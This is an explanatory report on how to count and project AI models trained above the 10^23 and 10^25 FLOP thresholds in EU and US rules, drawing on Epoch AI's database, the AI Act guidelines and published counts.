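# Counting and projecting AI models above the 10^23 and 10^25 FLOP training thresholds

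## Training compute, the legal thresholds and the model databases

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train an AI model. Since 2023, lawmakers in the European Union and the United States have used it to identify models that need closer supervision. A developer whose model exceeds a fixed amount of compute, called a threshold, takes on additional legal duties. The two main thresholds in EU law are 10^23 and 10^25 operations. Many developers do not disclose how much compute they used, and some may not announce their models at all, so counting the models above a threshold requires public databases and a lot of estimation. The main database for this purpose comes from Epoch AI, a research organisation that collects data on AI development.

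### FLOP and powers of ten

Training compute is measured in FLOP, or floating-point operations. Each is a single arithmetic step, such as multiplying two numbers. FLOP here always means a total, whereas chip makers use FLOPS or FLOP/s for a speed. *GPAI Sicherheitsstandards*, from the German trade site Digital Magazin, remarks that people confuse the two surprisingly often, even in official documents. If a developer has 1,000 chips that each sustain 10^15 FLOP/s, together they perform 10^18 operations a second and reach 10^23 FLOP in about 28 hours and 10^25 in about 116 days.

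The exponent is the number of zeros, so each step up, such as from 10^23 to 10^24, multiplies the amount by ten. This step is called an order of magnitude. The EU's two thresholds are two steps apart, a factor of 100. On this scale, the midpoint between 10^23 and 10^24 is about 3 × 10^23, so an estimate that is too high or too low by a factor of three is off by only about half a step. However, an error of that size can put a model near a threshold on the wrong side of it.

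Rahman, Owen and You (2024), in *Tracking large-scale AI models*, estimate that a 10^23 FLOP training run costs hundreds of thousands of dollars or more at December 2023 cloud prices. At the same prices, a 10^25 FLOP run costs at least tens of millions. Far fewer organisations can pay for a run of that size than for a 10^23 run, which a small company can afford.

Training OpenAI's GPT-3 (2020) took an estimated 3 × 10^23 FLOP. GPT-4 (2023) took an estimated 2 × 10^25, and Grok-3 (2025), from Elon Musk's company xAI, took an estimated 5 × 10^26. Grok-3 thus used more than 1,500 times as much compute as GPT-3, which came out less than five years earlier. The table also includes the legal thresholds and two models with downloadable weights, Falcon-180B and Meta's Llama 3 405B. Falcon-180B used roughly a fifth as much compute as GPT-4, according to Rahman and colleagues. The figure for Llama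 3 405B is an estimate by the Austrian regulator RTR, cited by Digital Magazin.

| Training compute (FLOP) | Model or legal line | Multiple of 10^23 |
|---|---|---|
| 10^23 | EU: indicative line for a general-purpose AI model | 1 |
| about 3 × 10^23 | GPT-3 | 3 |
| about 3.8 × 10^24 | Falcon-180B | 38 |
| 10^25 | EU: presumption of systemic risk | 100 |
| about 2 × 10^25 | GPT-4 | 200 |
| about 3.8 × 10^25 | Llama 3 405B | 380 |
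| 10^26 | US: line in federal and state rules | 1,000 |
| about 5 × 10^26 | Grok-3 | 5,000 |

### Why lawmakers use compute as a stand-in for capability

A developer can spend more compute on a model in two main ways, by giving it more parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts) or by training it on more data. Both tend to make the model better. Rahman and colleagues searched the top of benchmark leaderboards for large models because the models trained with the most compute tend to score best.

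Compute thresholds are also easier to administer, because a developer knows roughly how much compute a training run will take before it starts, whereas a capability test needs a model to test. *Recital 112* of the AI Act, as reproduced by the law firm Hannes Snellman, says that training a general-purpose model takes considerable planning, including the allocation of compute up front, so a provider can know ahead of time that its model will cross the threshold.

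Training compute is a rough proxy for a model's breadth and capability. A model trained with a lot of compute can still be narrow. In the dataset that Rahman and colleagues compiled, the first two models above 10^23 FLOP were AlphaGo Master and AlphaGo Zero, Go-playing systems that DeepMind published in 2017. No language model reached that scale until Google's Meena in 2020. The same amount of compute can also produce different levels of capability, since some developers train more efficiently than others and methods improve from year to year. Digital Magazin calls this a structural weakness of the criterion, because an efficient model below the threshold could have more dangerous capabilities than an inefficient one just above it.

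That objection holds for pairs of models near a threshold and for models from different years, but it is much weaker when two language models from the same year differ in training compute by a factor of 100. The EU's legislators anticipated it. They wrote, in the text on the European Commission's *Recital 111* page, that the threshold is an initial one, which should change as algorithms improve and hardware becomes more efficient, and should be supplemented with benchmarks of capability.

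### The European thresholds

The EU AI Act, published in July 2024, contains a chapter on general-purpose AI models, meaning models that can perform a wide range of tasks. According to the European Commission's *General-purpose AI obligations under the AI Act*, every provider of such a model must draw up technical documentation, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content. Providers of models "with systemic risk" must also notify the Commission, assess and mitigate risks, and report incidents. The 10^23 FLOP threshold helps determine which models count as general-purpose, and the 10^25 FLOP threshold helps determine which of those count as having systemic risk.

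The AI Act itself sets the higher threshold. Under the European Commission's *Article 51* text, a general-purpose model carries systemic risk if it has "high impact capabilities", and the law presumes that it has them once its cumulative training compute exceeds 10^25 FLOP. *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025), from the law blog Technology's Legal Edge, explains that a provider may contest the classification by showing, from the model's capabilities, that it does not present a systemic risk despite its compute. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold if its capabilities or impact are equivalent. A count of models above 10^25 FLOP therefore approximates the number of systemic-risk models, but can be too high or too low. The provider must notify the AI Office, the Commission's supervisory body for these models,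 within two weeks of the model meeting the condition or the provider learning that it will.

The 10^23 FLOP threshold has a weaker legal basis. It appears in the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025), published on 18 July 2025, two weeks before the obligations began to apply. PPC Land's *EU clarifies AI model thresholds in new regulatory guidelines* reports that a model meets the criterion if it was trained with more than 10^23 FLOP and can generate language, or images or video from text. The Commission calls this criterion indicative. The law firm Freshfields explains that a model above the threshold is not general-purpose if it only transcribes speech or sharpens images, and that a model below it can still qualify if it is general enough. The European Commission's *General FAQ* adds that the guidelines are not legally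 binding, because only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively, but that the Commission will base its enforcement on them.

The Commission raised the threshold late in the process, from 10^22 FLOP in its draft to 10^23. Freshfields noted that the higher figure would bring fewer models under the presumption.

Neither figure appears to have changed since. The Commission's page for the guidelines still has the July 2025 text. The Commission can amend the 10^25 threshold by delegated act, and a change has been under discussion for more than a year. In *EU countries will soon be informed on updating 'systemic' AI model threshold*, Bertuzzi (2025) reported that the Commission would brief member states on its plans in September 2025. An internal Commission note listed a review of the compute threshold among the priorities for 2026, according to LexisNexis' *EU Commission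 sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026). In April 2026, Bertuzzi (2026) reported in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that the Commission had still not committed to an update, and that tens of models were expected to pass the threshold in the following months. The Digital Omnibus on AI, a package of amendments to the Act that entered into force on 27 July 2026, postponed the rules for high-risk AI systems, but the consolidated Article 51 of that date still has 10^25.

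Crossing a training threshold can now have consequences for a provider. According to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope*, the AI Office gained the power on 2 August 2026 to request technical documentation from providers, run its own evaluations, demand corrective steps and impose fines. It sent its first formal requests for information on 29 August. Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* reports that one set concerned safety and security, and the other went to more than 30 companies that had not published detailed summaries of their training content.

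### The American thresholds

The usual threshold in the United States is 10^26 FLOP, but most of the federal rules that used it are gone. President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 required developers of models above that threshold to report to the federal government. It also set a lower threshold of 10^23 FLOP for models trained mainly on biological sequence data. President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025. A Commerce Department rule from the same month would have placed export controls on the weights of closed models at or above 10^26 FLOP, but the department announced in May 2025 that it would rescind the rule.

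The 10^26 threshold remains in state law. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since 1 January 2026, defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 operations. It requires developers of such models to publish information about them and to report critical safety incidents. The largest developers must also publish a safety framework.

### Epoch AI's database

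Epoch AI describes its public database as the largest of its kind. In July 2026 it held over 3,500 machine learning models, the oldest from 1950. Each record gives the model's training compute, parameter count and dataset size, as far as public information allows. Epoch takes these figures from the developer's publications where it can and otherwise estimates them. It marks each record "Confident", "Likely" or "Speculative" if it believes the figures are right within a factor of 3, 10 or 30, respectively. The data are free to download and use.

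Epoch divides the database into subsets, and the choice of subset matters, because only one of them matches a legal threshold.

- Large-scale models are those above 10^23 FLOP. The line is static, and Epoch chose it partly because regulators use it.
- Frontier models were among the ten largest by training compute when they came out. The bar rises as developers train larger models, so a system from the 1990s can be a frontier model on an amount of compute that is trivial today.
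- Notable models meet at least one test of importance. The model advanced the state of the art on a recognised benchmark, or a paper on it collected over 1,000 citations, or it had more than a million monthly users, or it was historically significant, or it cost more than a million dollars to develop.
- The full set also takes in models that fit none of these descriptions. Epoch's staff came across many of them during other research, for example on algorithmic progress or on AI for biology, as Epoch AI's *Data on AI Models* (2025) explains.

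The subsets overlap heavily, and GPT-4 belongs to all of them. But a little-known language model that a company trained last month for half a million dollars may belong only to the large-scale subset. Counts made from good data most often come out too low because they start from the notable models and miss models like this one.

The large-scale subset also differs from the EU's class of general-purpose models. When Rahman and colleagues first published it in April 2024, it had 81 models, seven of which were trained on audio, images or games without any language data. Another 86 models were "unconfirmed" because their developers had published too little to support an estimate, but they might well have exceeded 10^23 FLOP.

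Epoch's data page gives a total for the whole database but not for the subsets. Users have to filter the file to get the current subset sizes. Because Epoch updates the file daily, any count should be reported with the date of the copy used. Epoch's documentation still lists "over two thousand" models, well below the total on the data page.

### Who needs a count, and the order of the work

The most obvious user is the AI Office, which has to staff for the notifications, risk assessments and incident reports from providers above 10^25 FLOP, and for a much larger group with lighter duties above 10^23. For staffing, the number of new models per year matters more than the total to date, and the number of separate companies also matters. An independent count would also show the AI Office where a notification should have arrived but has not. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) summarises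 an open letter to EU leaders that criticises basing the most demanding duties on what providers declare about themselves, and calls for the EU to build the capacity to verify such claims, including claims about compute use.

A legislator choosing a threshold needs model counts at several possible values. The Commission's move from 10^22 to 10^23 FLOP shows how much a tenfold change can affect the count. Rahman and colleagues estimated that hundreds of models were above 10^22 by early 2024, compared with 81 confirmed models above 10^23.

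Forecasters want to know how fast the number of models above a threshold will grow, and when that threshold will stop singling out the leading models. Rahman and colleagues calculated that if the compute used in the largest training runs kept quadrupling each year, a model trained with 10^24 FLOP would have used less than a thousandth of the compute of the top models by 2026. They concluded that thresholds may have to rise to keep pace with the most advanced models.

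All of these users depend on the same chain of work:

1. Define what counts as one model, and which models are in scope.
2. Search for candidates, including those that English-language sources overlook.
3. Estimate the training compute of each candidate whose developer has not disclosed it.
4. Handle the error in those estimates, above all for models close to the line.
5. Project the count forward from the growth of training compute.
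6. Test the projection against other projections and against what developers went on to release.

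## Deciding which models belong in the count

Before estimating training compute, anyone counting models has to decide what counts as a single model and which models are in scope. Both questions have more than one reasonable answer, and the choices can change the total by a factor of two or more.

### Training runs, releases and modified models

Developers usually make a language model in two stages. In pre-training, they train it on a very large dataset, which gives it most of its general abilities. In post-training, they adjust the result, for example so that it follows instructions or works through problems step by step. Fine-tuning on a smaller, specialised dataset is one kind of post-training. A developer can post-train the same pre-trained model several times and release each result under its own name. If the weights are public, anyone can do this, so there can be many more releases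 than pre-training runs.

Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025), which projects future counts, includes a model only if it involved a new training run above the threshold. DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1, which DeepSeek post-trained from V3, together count as one model. OpenAI's GPT-4o also counts as one. Epoch applies a similar rule to its mid-2025 list of 33 models trained with at least 10^25 FLOP, so the many fine-tuned versions of Meta's Llama 3.1 405B don't add to that total. Epoch doesn't count post-trained variants separately because they are numerous and hard to track, but it acknowledges that some could be important and that a policy framework might count each deployed variant.

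The rule is hard to apply when a developer does not say what it built a model from. Epoch lists OpenAI's GPT-4o and its reasoning models o1 and o3 as three separate entries. Epoch thinks OpenAI probably built o1 and o3 on a model at least as capable as GPT-4o. If that model was GPT-4o, the rule that merges V3 and R1 would also merge these three entries into one.

The EU defines a single model much as Epoch does. Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), a model's lifecycle begins with its large pre-training run, and it remains the same model whatever the provider does to it afterwards, before or after release. DeepSeek-V3 and R1 would therefore count as one model under this rule too.

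The two approaches differ when a different company does the later work. The guidelines treat that company as the provider of the modified model if the modification uses more than a third of the original's training compute. Llama 3.1 405B took an estimated 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP to train, so a company would have to use about 1.3 × 10^25 FLOP to modify it, which is above the threshold for systemic risk. Ordinary fine-tuning uses far less. A model modified with that much compute would also count as a systemic-risk model, because the original is one.

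If a modifier cannot find out or estimate how much compute the original model took, the guidelines substitute a third of the legal threshold, which is about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP if the original is a systemic-risk model and 3.3 × 10^22 if it is another general-purpose model. That modifier can therefore face a lower bar than one modifying an equally large model with published figures. For a model the size of Llama 3.1 405B, the substitute is about a quarter of the normal amount.

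The one-third rule is an indicative test of whether a modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The European Commission expects few modifications to meet the rule at present, but more as companies spend more compute on them. When a customer fine-tunes a model through the developer's own interface, it may be unclear who the modifier is, and the Commission suggests looking at who controls the weights.

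In April 2025, the other detailed projection from that spring, *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025), warned that modified models could push the legal total above its forecast. It gave the example of a company that adds software around a model before offering it to users. Adding software uses no training compute, so it does not meet the one-third criterion in the guidelines, which came out three months later. This source of undercounting now looks smaller than it did to Kumar and Manning.

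### Which compute the EU rules add up

The guidelines define training compute in two ways. For a general-purpose model without systemic risk, it is the compute that directly contributed to updating the model's parameters. For deciding whether a model exceeds 10^25 FLOP, it is the cumulative amount, which as a general rule takes in all compute that contributed to the model's capabilities. The guidelines give examples of what belongs in the cumulative total:

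| Use of compute | In the cumulative total? |
|---|---|
| Pre-training and fine-tuning | Yes |
| Generating training data that is not public, including samples later discarded | Yes |
| Training earlier weights that the developer merges or uses as a starting point | Yes |
| Generating training data that is publicly accessible | No |
| Training a larger "parent" model whose outputs teach a smaller one (distillation) | No |
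| Training reward models, which score a model's answers | No |
| Evaluations and red-teaming (deliberate attempts to make the model misbehave) | No |
| Failed experiments and research from which only the staff learned something | No |
| Repeating calculations to save memory | No |

These rules matter most for reasoning models such as R1 and o1. Developers train these models partly by reinforcement learning. The model attempts many problems, a program or another model scores the attempts, and training changes the parameters to make high-scoring attempts more likely. Recital 97 of the AI Act names reinforcement learning as a training method, but the annex on counting compute does not mention it.

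The compute for the parameter updates clearly counts. Generating the attempts also takes a lot of compute, and whether that counts is a matter of interpretation. The closest case in the guidelines is non-public synthetic data, meaning training data that a model has produced. If a developer generates 100 samples and trains on the best 10, the compute for all 100 counts. Attempts at problems serve much the same purpose and also contribute to the model's capabilities, so the natural reading is that the compute for generating them belongs in the cumulative total. It is less clear that it belongs in the narrower total for models without systemic risk, since generating an attempt does not itself update any parameters.

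Suppose a developer pre-trains a model with 8 × 10^24 FLOP and then uses another 3 × 10^24 FLOP for reinforcement learning. The cumulative total is 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP, which puts the model above the 10^25 threshold even though pre-training alone did not. An outsider who works only from the parameter count and the amount of pre-training data would leave it out. If a different company did the same reinforcement learning, it would become a provider itself, because it would have used more than a third of the original compute. The modified model's total would also be 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP, because the compute used to train the original weights counts too.

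A model can also cross the threshold after its release. The guidelines tell providers whose models are below 10^25 FLOP to keep tracking compute throughout the model's lifecycle, and to notify the Commission if further training will take the model over the threshold. A database that records compute only at release would miss these later crossings.

Under the distillation rule, by contrast, a small model can get much of its ability from a parent model trained with 10^26 FLOP and still fall below 10^25, because the parent's training compute does not count towards the small model's total. The developer does have to count the compute used to generate non-public training data with the parent, but this may be a small fraction of the compute used to train the parent.

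### Notable models and all models

The next choice is which set of models to count from, and at 10^23 FLOP it affects the total more than anything else. In May 2025, Epoch AI knew of at least 324 models likely to be above that threshold. Of these, 156 met Epoch's criteria for notability, and only 84 of those had a specific compute estimate. Someone who downloaded the notable models and counted those with an estimate above 10^23 FLOP would have found about a quarter of those 324.

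Requiring notability removed 168 models, and requiring a numerical compute estimate removed another 72. Epoch can use evidence such as a model's performance and the hardware available to its developer to judge that the model is probably above a threshold, even when it can't say by how much. Notable models of every size often lack compute estimates. For 2023, the database had 70 notable models with their own training runs, but compute figures for only 44.

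The notability filter excludes a much smaller share of models near the frontier. A 10^25 FLOP run easily passes the million-dollar cost test, so the model does not need citations or users. A run just above 10^23 FLOP can cost less than that, and the model then has to pass one of the other tests. Most models never do, and those that do may take years. The largest models also tend to be publicly known, whereas a company can train a small one for its own use and never mention it.

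At 10^25, missing estimates are the larger problem. Of the 33 models on Epoch AI's mid-2025 list, 25 have a numerical estimate. Epoch AI included the other eight, among them o1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and the video model Sora, because of their performance and their developers' resources. Requiring a numerical estimate would shrink this list by about a quarter, while at 10^23 the two filters together removed about three quarters.

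So a count above 10^23 FLOP should start from every model in the database. A count above 10^25 can start from the notable models, as long as it keeps those without a compute estimate. The notable models may not be enough for much longer, because their coverage depends on how far the threshold is below the frontier. When GPT-4 came out in 2023, 10^25 FLOP was close to the largest training run. By February 2025, Grok-3 had used about 46 times the 10^25 threshold. As 10^25 runs become cheaper, more of them will produce models that few people outside the company that trained them notice.

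Both 2025 projections use the notable models. Kumar and Manning say this pushes their median estimates towards a lower bound, especially for models several orders of magnitude below the frontier. Epoch likewise warns that the total number of models at such levels could be four or more times its projection.

### Unreleased and withdrawn models

Epoch put Llama 4 Behemoth on its 10^25 list while Meta was still training it, with a preliminary estimate of 5.2 × 10^25 FLOP. The Wall Street Journal reported in May 2025 that Meta had postponed the release, and Meta does not appear to have released it since. Behemoth belongs in a count of training runs above 10^25 FLOP if its run got that far, but not in a count of models that people can use. A list that includes models still in training needs a set date for checking whether they were finished and released.

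The law can apply to a model before the public knows about it. The European Commission expects a developer to estimate cumulative compute before starting the large pre-training run, and an estimate above 10^25 FLOP is enough to trigger the duty to notify. The Commission's files may therefore include models that are months from release or will never be released.

A private model can still belong in the legal count. The Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used only for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market. But under the guidelines, a model counts as placed on the market, even if the developer gives no one direct access to it, when the developer uses it in internal processes that are essential to a product or service for others, or that affect people's rights in the EU. Public databases may have no record of such a model.

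Withdrawn models have the opposite effect. A cumulative count keeps models that their developers have retired, so the total never falls. This is appropriate for measuring how many training runs have reached a certain scale, but it overstates how many models are available today. Counting available models requires recording each model's withdrawal date as well as its release date.

### From a database count to a legal count

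Kumar and Manning caution that their figures do not translate directly into the number of models covered by the AI Act, and they give four reasons why the legal number could be lower. The guidelines have since clarified three of these but do not address the remaining one, that the rules may discourage companies from releasing models that would fall under them.

Geography is one of these. The Act does not cover a model that its developer offers only in China. But uploading the weights to a public repository from which people in the EU can download them places the model on the EU market. Another company can also place it on that market by building it into a product and selling it there. In that case the original developer is the provider, unless it has clearly and unequivocally ruled out distribution and use in the EU. If it has, the company selling the product becomes the provider and takes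 on the duties, but the model stays in the count.

The Act applies to models already on the market before August 2025, though Kumar and Manning also thought it might not. Providers of these models have until 2 August 2027 to comply. Leaving these models out of the count would remove almost everything on Epoch's mid-2025 list.

The last uncertainty concerns models that produce only images or video. Sora and Google DeepMind's Veo 2 and Veo 3 are all on the list, and Kumar and Manning could not tell whether the Act would treat such models as general-purpose. The European Commission's indicative criterion includes them if they work from text prompts. According to the guidelines, these models usually have a narrower range of abilities but may still qualify because they can produce many kinds of visual content. A count should include Sora and Veo by default but flag them, because a provider could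 still argue that its model performs only a narrow set of tasks.

*Article 52* requires the European Commission to publish a list of systemic-risk models and keep it up to date, subject to the protection of trade secrets. The list should eventually provide an official figure to compare with, but it would not match a perfect count of models above 10^25 FLOP, because the Commission can add models below the threshold and exempt models above it.

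### Dates and the exact threshold

A cumulative count includes every model released up to a given date, while an annual count includes only those released in one year. An annual count also requires a rule for dating models. OpenAI announced o3 in December 2024 but released it in April 2025, so the rule determines which year it counts toward. The count for the most recent year is usually too low because databases take time to add new models. For this reason, Kumar and Manning excluded 2024 from the data for their forecasting model, even though they published in April 2025.

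The count also depends on whether a model must reach the threshold or exceed it. The AI Act's threshold is "greater than" 10^25 FLOP, while Epoch AI's list includes models with "at least" that amount. Inflection reported exactly 10^25 FLOP for Inflection-2. Epoch calculated 8.4 × 10^24 FLOP for Inflection-2.5 but lists it at 10^25, on the assumption that the newer and better model used at least as much compute as its predecessor. The EU's wording excludes both models, which reduces the list from 33 to 31. The data aren't precise enough to support this distinction, because a published figure of 1.0 × 10^25 is rounded and the true amount could be slightly higher or lower.

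### Ten models counted three ways

The table applies three sets of rules to ten models from Epoch's list. The first column of results uses the list's own rules, which include models at exactly 10^25 FLOP, models in training and models without a numerical estimate. The strict count includes only released models with a numerical estimate above 10^25. The EU approximation includes released models that are probably above 10^25, with or without a numerical estimate, and counts everything a developer builds on one pre-training run as one model. It assumes that OpenAI built o1 and o3 on GPT-4o, that video models qualify as general-purpose, and that every released model is available in the EU.

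| Model | Released | Epoch's estimate (FLOP) | Epoch's list | Strict count | EU approximation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 2023 | 2.1 × 10^25 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Inflection-2 | 2023 | 1.0 × 10^25 | Yes | No | No |
| GPT-4o | 2024 | 3.8 × 10^25 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 2024 | 3.8 × 10^25 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| o1 | 2024 | None | Yes | No | Part of GPT-4o |
| Sora | 2024 | None | Yes | No | Yes |
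| Veo 2 | 2024 | None | Yes | No | Yes |
| Grok-3 | 2025 | 4.6 × 10^26 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| o3 | 2025 | None | Yes | No | Part of GPT-4o |
| Llama 4 Behemoth | No | 5.2 × 10^25 (preliminary) | Yes | No | No |
| **Total** | | | **10** | **4** | **6** |
| **Released in 2024** | | | **5** | **2** | **4** |

The three counts use the same compute estimates, but their totals range from four to ten. The EU figure is the least certain. It would rise to eight if o1 and o3 each had their own pre-training run above the threshold, and fall to four if they belong with GPT-4o but the video models are too narrow to count.

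The number of companies varies less than the number of models. Epoch's list has five developers for these ten models, the strict count has three and the EU approximation has four. The number of companies may be more useful for some of the AI Office's work, since the Office deals with providers.

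## Searching for models, and the counts found so far

No public register of AI training runs exists, so anyone counting models has to search for them. Epoch AI has described two of its searches in detail, one for each EU threshold. The search at 10^23 FLOP has to be wide because some developers may have received little coverage in the English-language press. The search at 10^25 FLOP can start from a list of companies.

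### The search for models above 10^23 FLOP

Rahman and colleagues began their April 2024 search with benchmark leaderboards. Their main source was Papers With Code, a site that matched machine learning papers with their code and collected benchmark results. They looked at the top-scoring model on every benchmark with more than 100 submitted results. For every model on the site with at least a billion parameters, they also estimated training compute from the model's paper.

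They then checked several language model leaderboards, including Stanford University's Holistic Evaluation of Language Models (HELM) and Chatbot Arena, where users chat with two models at once and pick the better answer. They also used two Chinese leaderboards, SuperCLUE and OpenCompass, to find models missing from Epoch's database.

The next source was Hugging Face, a repository of downloadable model weights. Rahman and colleagues used its programming interface to list every model with more than 100 downloads and at least a billion parameters. The parameter filter excludes very few models above 10^23 FLOP. By a common rule of thumb, training takes six operations per parameter for each token (a word or piece of a word) in the training text, so a model with a billion parameters would need about 17 trillion tokens to reach 10^23 FLOP.

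To find models that English-language media had overlooked, they searched the web in 15 other languages, including Chinese, Hindi, Persian and Hebrew. For each language, they chose three to six AI terms and the most popular search engine, then looked at the top 100 results for each term, going back to 2020, for a total of 4,500 to 9,000 results. Chinese was among the most productive languages. Baidu searches for translated phrases such as "trillion parameter" and "large AI model" turned up many large models that were new to them.

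They also read the blogs and press releases of the leading developers, though not exhaustively. Searches of the academic literature found nothing that the other methods had missed. Only 53 of the 81 models in the final dataset had a paper or similar academic document, and only 17 had appeared in a peer-reviewed journal or conference. A count limited to peer-reviewed work would therefore have included about a fifth of the total, and one limited to downloadable models would have included 38, less than half.

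Rahman and colleagues built their separate table of unconfirmed models in four steps:

1. They took the models in Epoch's database from 2022 or later that had no compute figure.
2. They removed models with fewer than 3 billion parameters or fewer than 10 billion training data points.
3. They removed models that a developer had fine-tuned from another model.
4. They inspected the rest by hand and removed those that had probably used less than 10^23 FLOP, judging by the training hardware or the model's abilities.

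This left 86 models, among them Anthropic's Claude 3 and OpenAI's Sora. Anthropic and Alibaba rank higher among developers when the unconfirmed models are included, so a count of confirmed models alone under-represents companies that publish little about their training.

The 3-billion-parameter minimum may be too high for anyone repeating the procedure today. By the same rule of thumb, a 2-billion-parameter model crosses 10^23 FLOP when trained on a little over 8 trillion tokens, and this filter would remove it.

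### What the wide search misses

Some models leave almost no public trace. Rahman and colleagues cited Darktrace and McAfee, whose security products are proprietary and come with few technical details. A developer can also keep a large model secret. Rahman and colleagues did not know how many secret models there were. They suggested working out which organisations are capable of training one, but did not attempt it.

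For many chatbots, it is hard to tell whether the company trained its own model. Salesforce's EinsteinGPT could have run on an OpenAI model or on one of Salesforce's own. ByteDance's Tako almost certainly did not use GPT-4, but nobody outside the company knew how much compute was used to train its model. YouChat and the writing service rytr used OpenAI's models. Counting every such product would count some OpenAI models several times, while leaving them all out would miss some separate models.

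The filters also leave gaps. Looking only at the top model on a benchmark misses the runner-up, unless it appears elsewhere. The download filter can miss a large model that a company has uploaded but few people have downloaded.

Papers With Code has since closed, so nobody can repeat that part of the search. The loss probably matters more for fields such as computer vision, where the site collected results otherwise scattered across papers, than for language models, which have plenty of other leaderboards.

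The news search is the easiest part to automate. After the 2024 search, Epoch set up a program that covered five of the 15 languages each month, aiming to find any model within three months of its release. By October 2026, Epoch was running an automated search every week through Google's search interface, and its staff were adding other models by hand. An automated search can pick up announcements in many languages at low cost, but it can't find a model that nobody has announced, and it often can't determine whether a product has its own model or how much compute the training took.

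### The search for models above 10^25 FLOP

Epoch AI used a narrower procedure for its mid-2025 list:

1. **Developers with enough hardware.** Epoch reviewed all recent releases from Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, xAI, NVIDIA and ByteDance. It looked more briefly at the other developers in its database of notable models.
2. **General leaderboards.** To find models from lesser-known developers, it checked Chatbot Arena, HELM and common language benchmarks. It took the lowest score among three models that it believed had reached 10^25 FLOP (the original GPT-4, Inflection-2 and Gemini Ultra) and looked for any model that matched or beat it.
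3. **Chinese leaderboards.** On CompassRank and CompassArena, it looked at every model that scored above models known to be just under 10^25 FLOP, such as Yi Lightning and Llama-3 70B. This lower cut-off brought in more candidates.
4. **Hugging Face.** It checked the most-downloaded large models.
5. **Image and video services.** These have no standard benchmarks, so Epoch examined the leading services one at a time.

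Epoch compared each video service with Meta's Movie Gen, which reportedly took slightly less than 10^25 FLOP to train. It left out models that were released within a year of Movie Gen and performed worse. Sora and Google DeepMind's Veo 2 did better in user preference tests, and their developers had ample hardware, so Epoch included them. Kling and Seedance also performed well, but Epoch judged that their developers' hardware made a training run of that size unlikely, and it listed them among the models it could not rule out. It found no image, audio, biology or game-playing models above 10^25 FLOP.

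The seven companies in the first step account for 20 of the 33 models on the list. Of the other 13, five came from Anthropic and the rest from Inflection, Mistral, Zhipu (the developer of the GLM models), Huawei and Aramco. A regulator that monitored only the companies on Epoch's hardware list would have missed more than a third of the models.

The leaderboard steps can miss a model that used a lot of compute but scored badly, because the developer trained it inefficiently or for a purpose that the benchmarks do not test. As training methods improve, more models trained with less than 10^25 FLOP can also match the original GPT-4. These models slow the search, but they do not make the count wrong as long as someone estimates their compute before adding them. A repeat of the search would need a higher score cut-off, based on recent models with known compute.

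### The published counts

All the totals in the table come from Epoch's data, but they do not all include the same kinds of models.

| Threshold (FLOP) | Date of count | Models | What the figure includes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^23 | 5 April 2024 | 167 | 81 confirmed and 86 unconfirmed |
| 10^23 | 19 June 2024 | over 180 | Probably both confirmed and unconfirmed |
| 10^23 | 22 October 2024 | 221 | 127 confirmed and 94 unconfirmed |
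| 10^23 | 30 May 2025 | at least 324 | Models likely to be above the threshold |
| 10^23 | 27 November 2026 | 521 | Models that were, or may have been, above it |
| 10^25 | End of 2024 | 24 | Models believed to be above the threshold |
| 10^25 | April 2025 | about 30 | Publicly available models |
| 10^25 | June 2025 | 33 | Models believed to be above it; a further 22 not ruled out |

The June 2024 figure comes from Epoch AI's announcement of its data hub, and the announcement's date comes from Epoch AI's *Changelog*. The October 2024 figures come from Epoch AI's *Large-Scale AI Models* (2024), which describes the database as having "over 200 models" trained with more than 10^23 FLOP. The confirmed and unconfirmed models total 221. Only 127 of them had known compute, though the page in one place refers to 221 models "with known compute".

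Mixing up these categories can badly distort a growth rate. The count that includes models without a compute estimate grew from 221 in October 2024 to 324 in May 2025, a factor of about 1.5. Comparing the 324 with only the 127 confirmed models of October 2024 would give a factor of 2.6.

The latest count of models above 10^23 FLOP comes from Epoch AI's *Records*, the guide to the database's fields. On 27 November 2026, the database marked 521 of its 3,731 models as ones that used, or may have used, at least 10^23 FLOP. Epoch had a training compute figure for only 1,429 models of all sizes, and the guide does not show how many of the 521 have one. Users can find that number by downloading the database and filtering it on both fields.

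The base model field is also worth checking. Epoch has filled it in for 709 models that were fine-tuned from another model. Epoch's training compute totals include the pre-training of the original, so a fine-tuned version of a large model could carry the mark without a new run above the threshold. The 521 marked entries may therefore represent fewer separate training runs.

Epoch's total grew by about 14 models a month between October 2024 and May 2025, and by about 11 a month between then and November 2026. Epoch adds models to the total as it finds them, so the slower growth may reflect changes in its staff time or sources rather than fewer releases by developers.

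The count of models above 10^25 FLOP also depends on how thoroughly someone searches. In October 2024, Epoch AI wrote that "a few models" probably exceeded the threshold, and named GPT-4 and Gemini Ultra. By the end of that year the count was 24. More than a dozen of those 24 were already out in October, including GPT-4 Turbo and Claude 3 Opus. Their developers had not disclosed the training compute, and Epoch included them after estimating it by less direct methods.

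Epoch believed that the 22 models it could not rule out were below 10^25 FLOP, whereas it thought that most of the unconfirmed models in its October 2024 count did exceed 10^23. Adding the 22 to the 33 gives 55, a high estimate for models known to Epoch in mid-2025. The 33 are themselves uncertain, because most rest on indirect evidence.

### The age of the 10^25 list

On 24 November 2026, Epoch AI's page on models above 10^25 FLOP still listed the same 33 models as in mid-2025, so the count was about 17 months old. The page also gives the current size of the whole database, over 3,700 models, which can make the list look more recent than it is.

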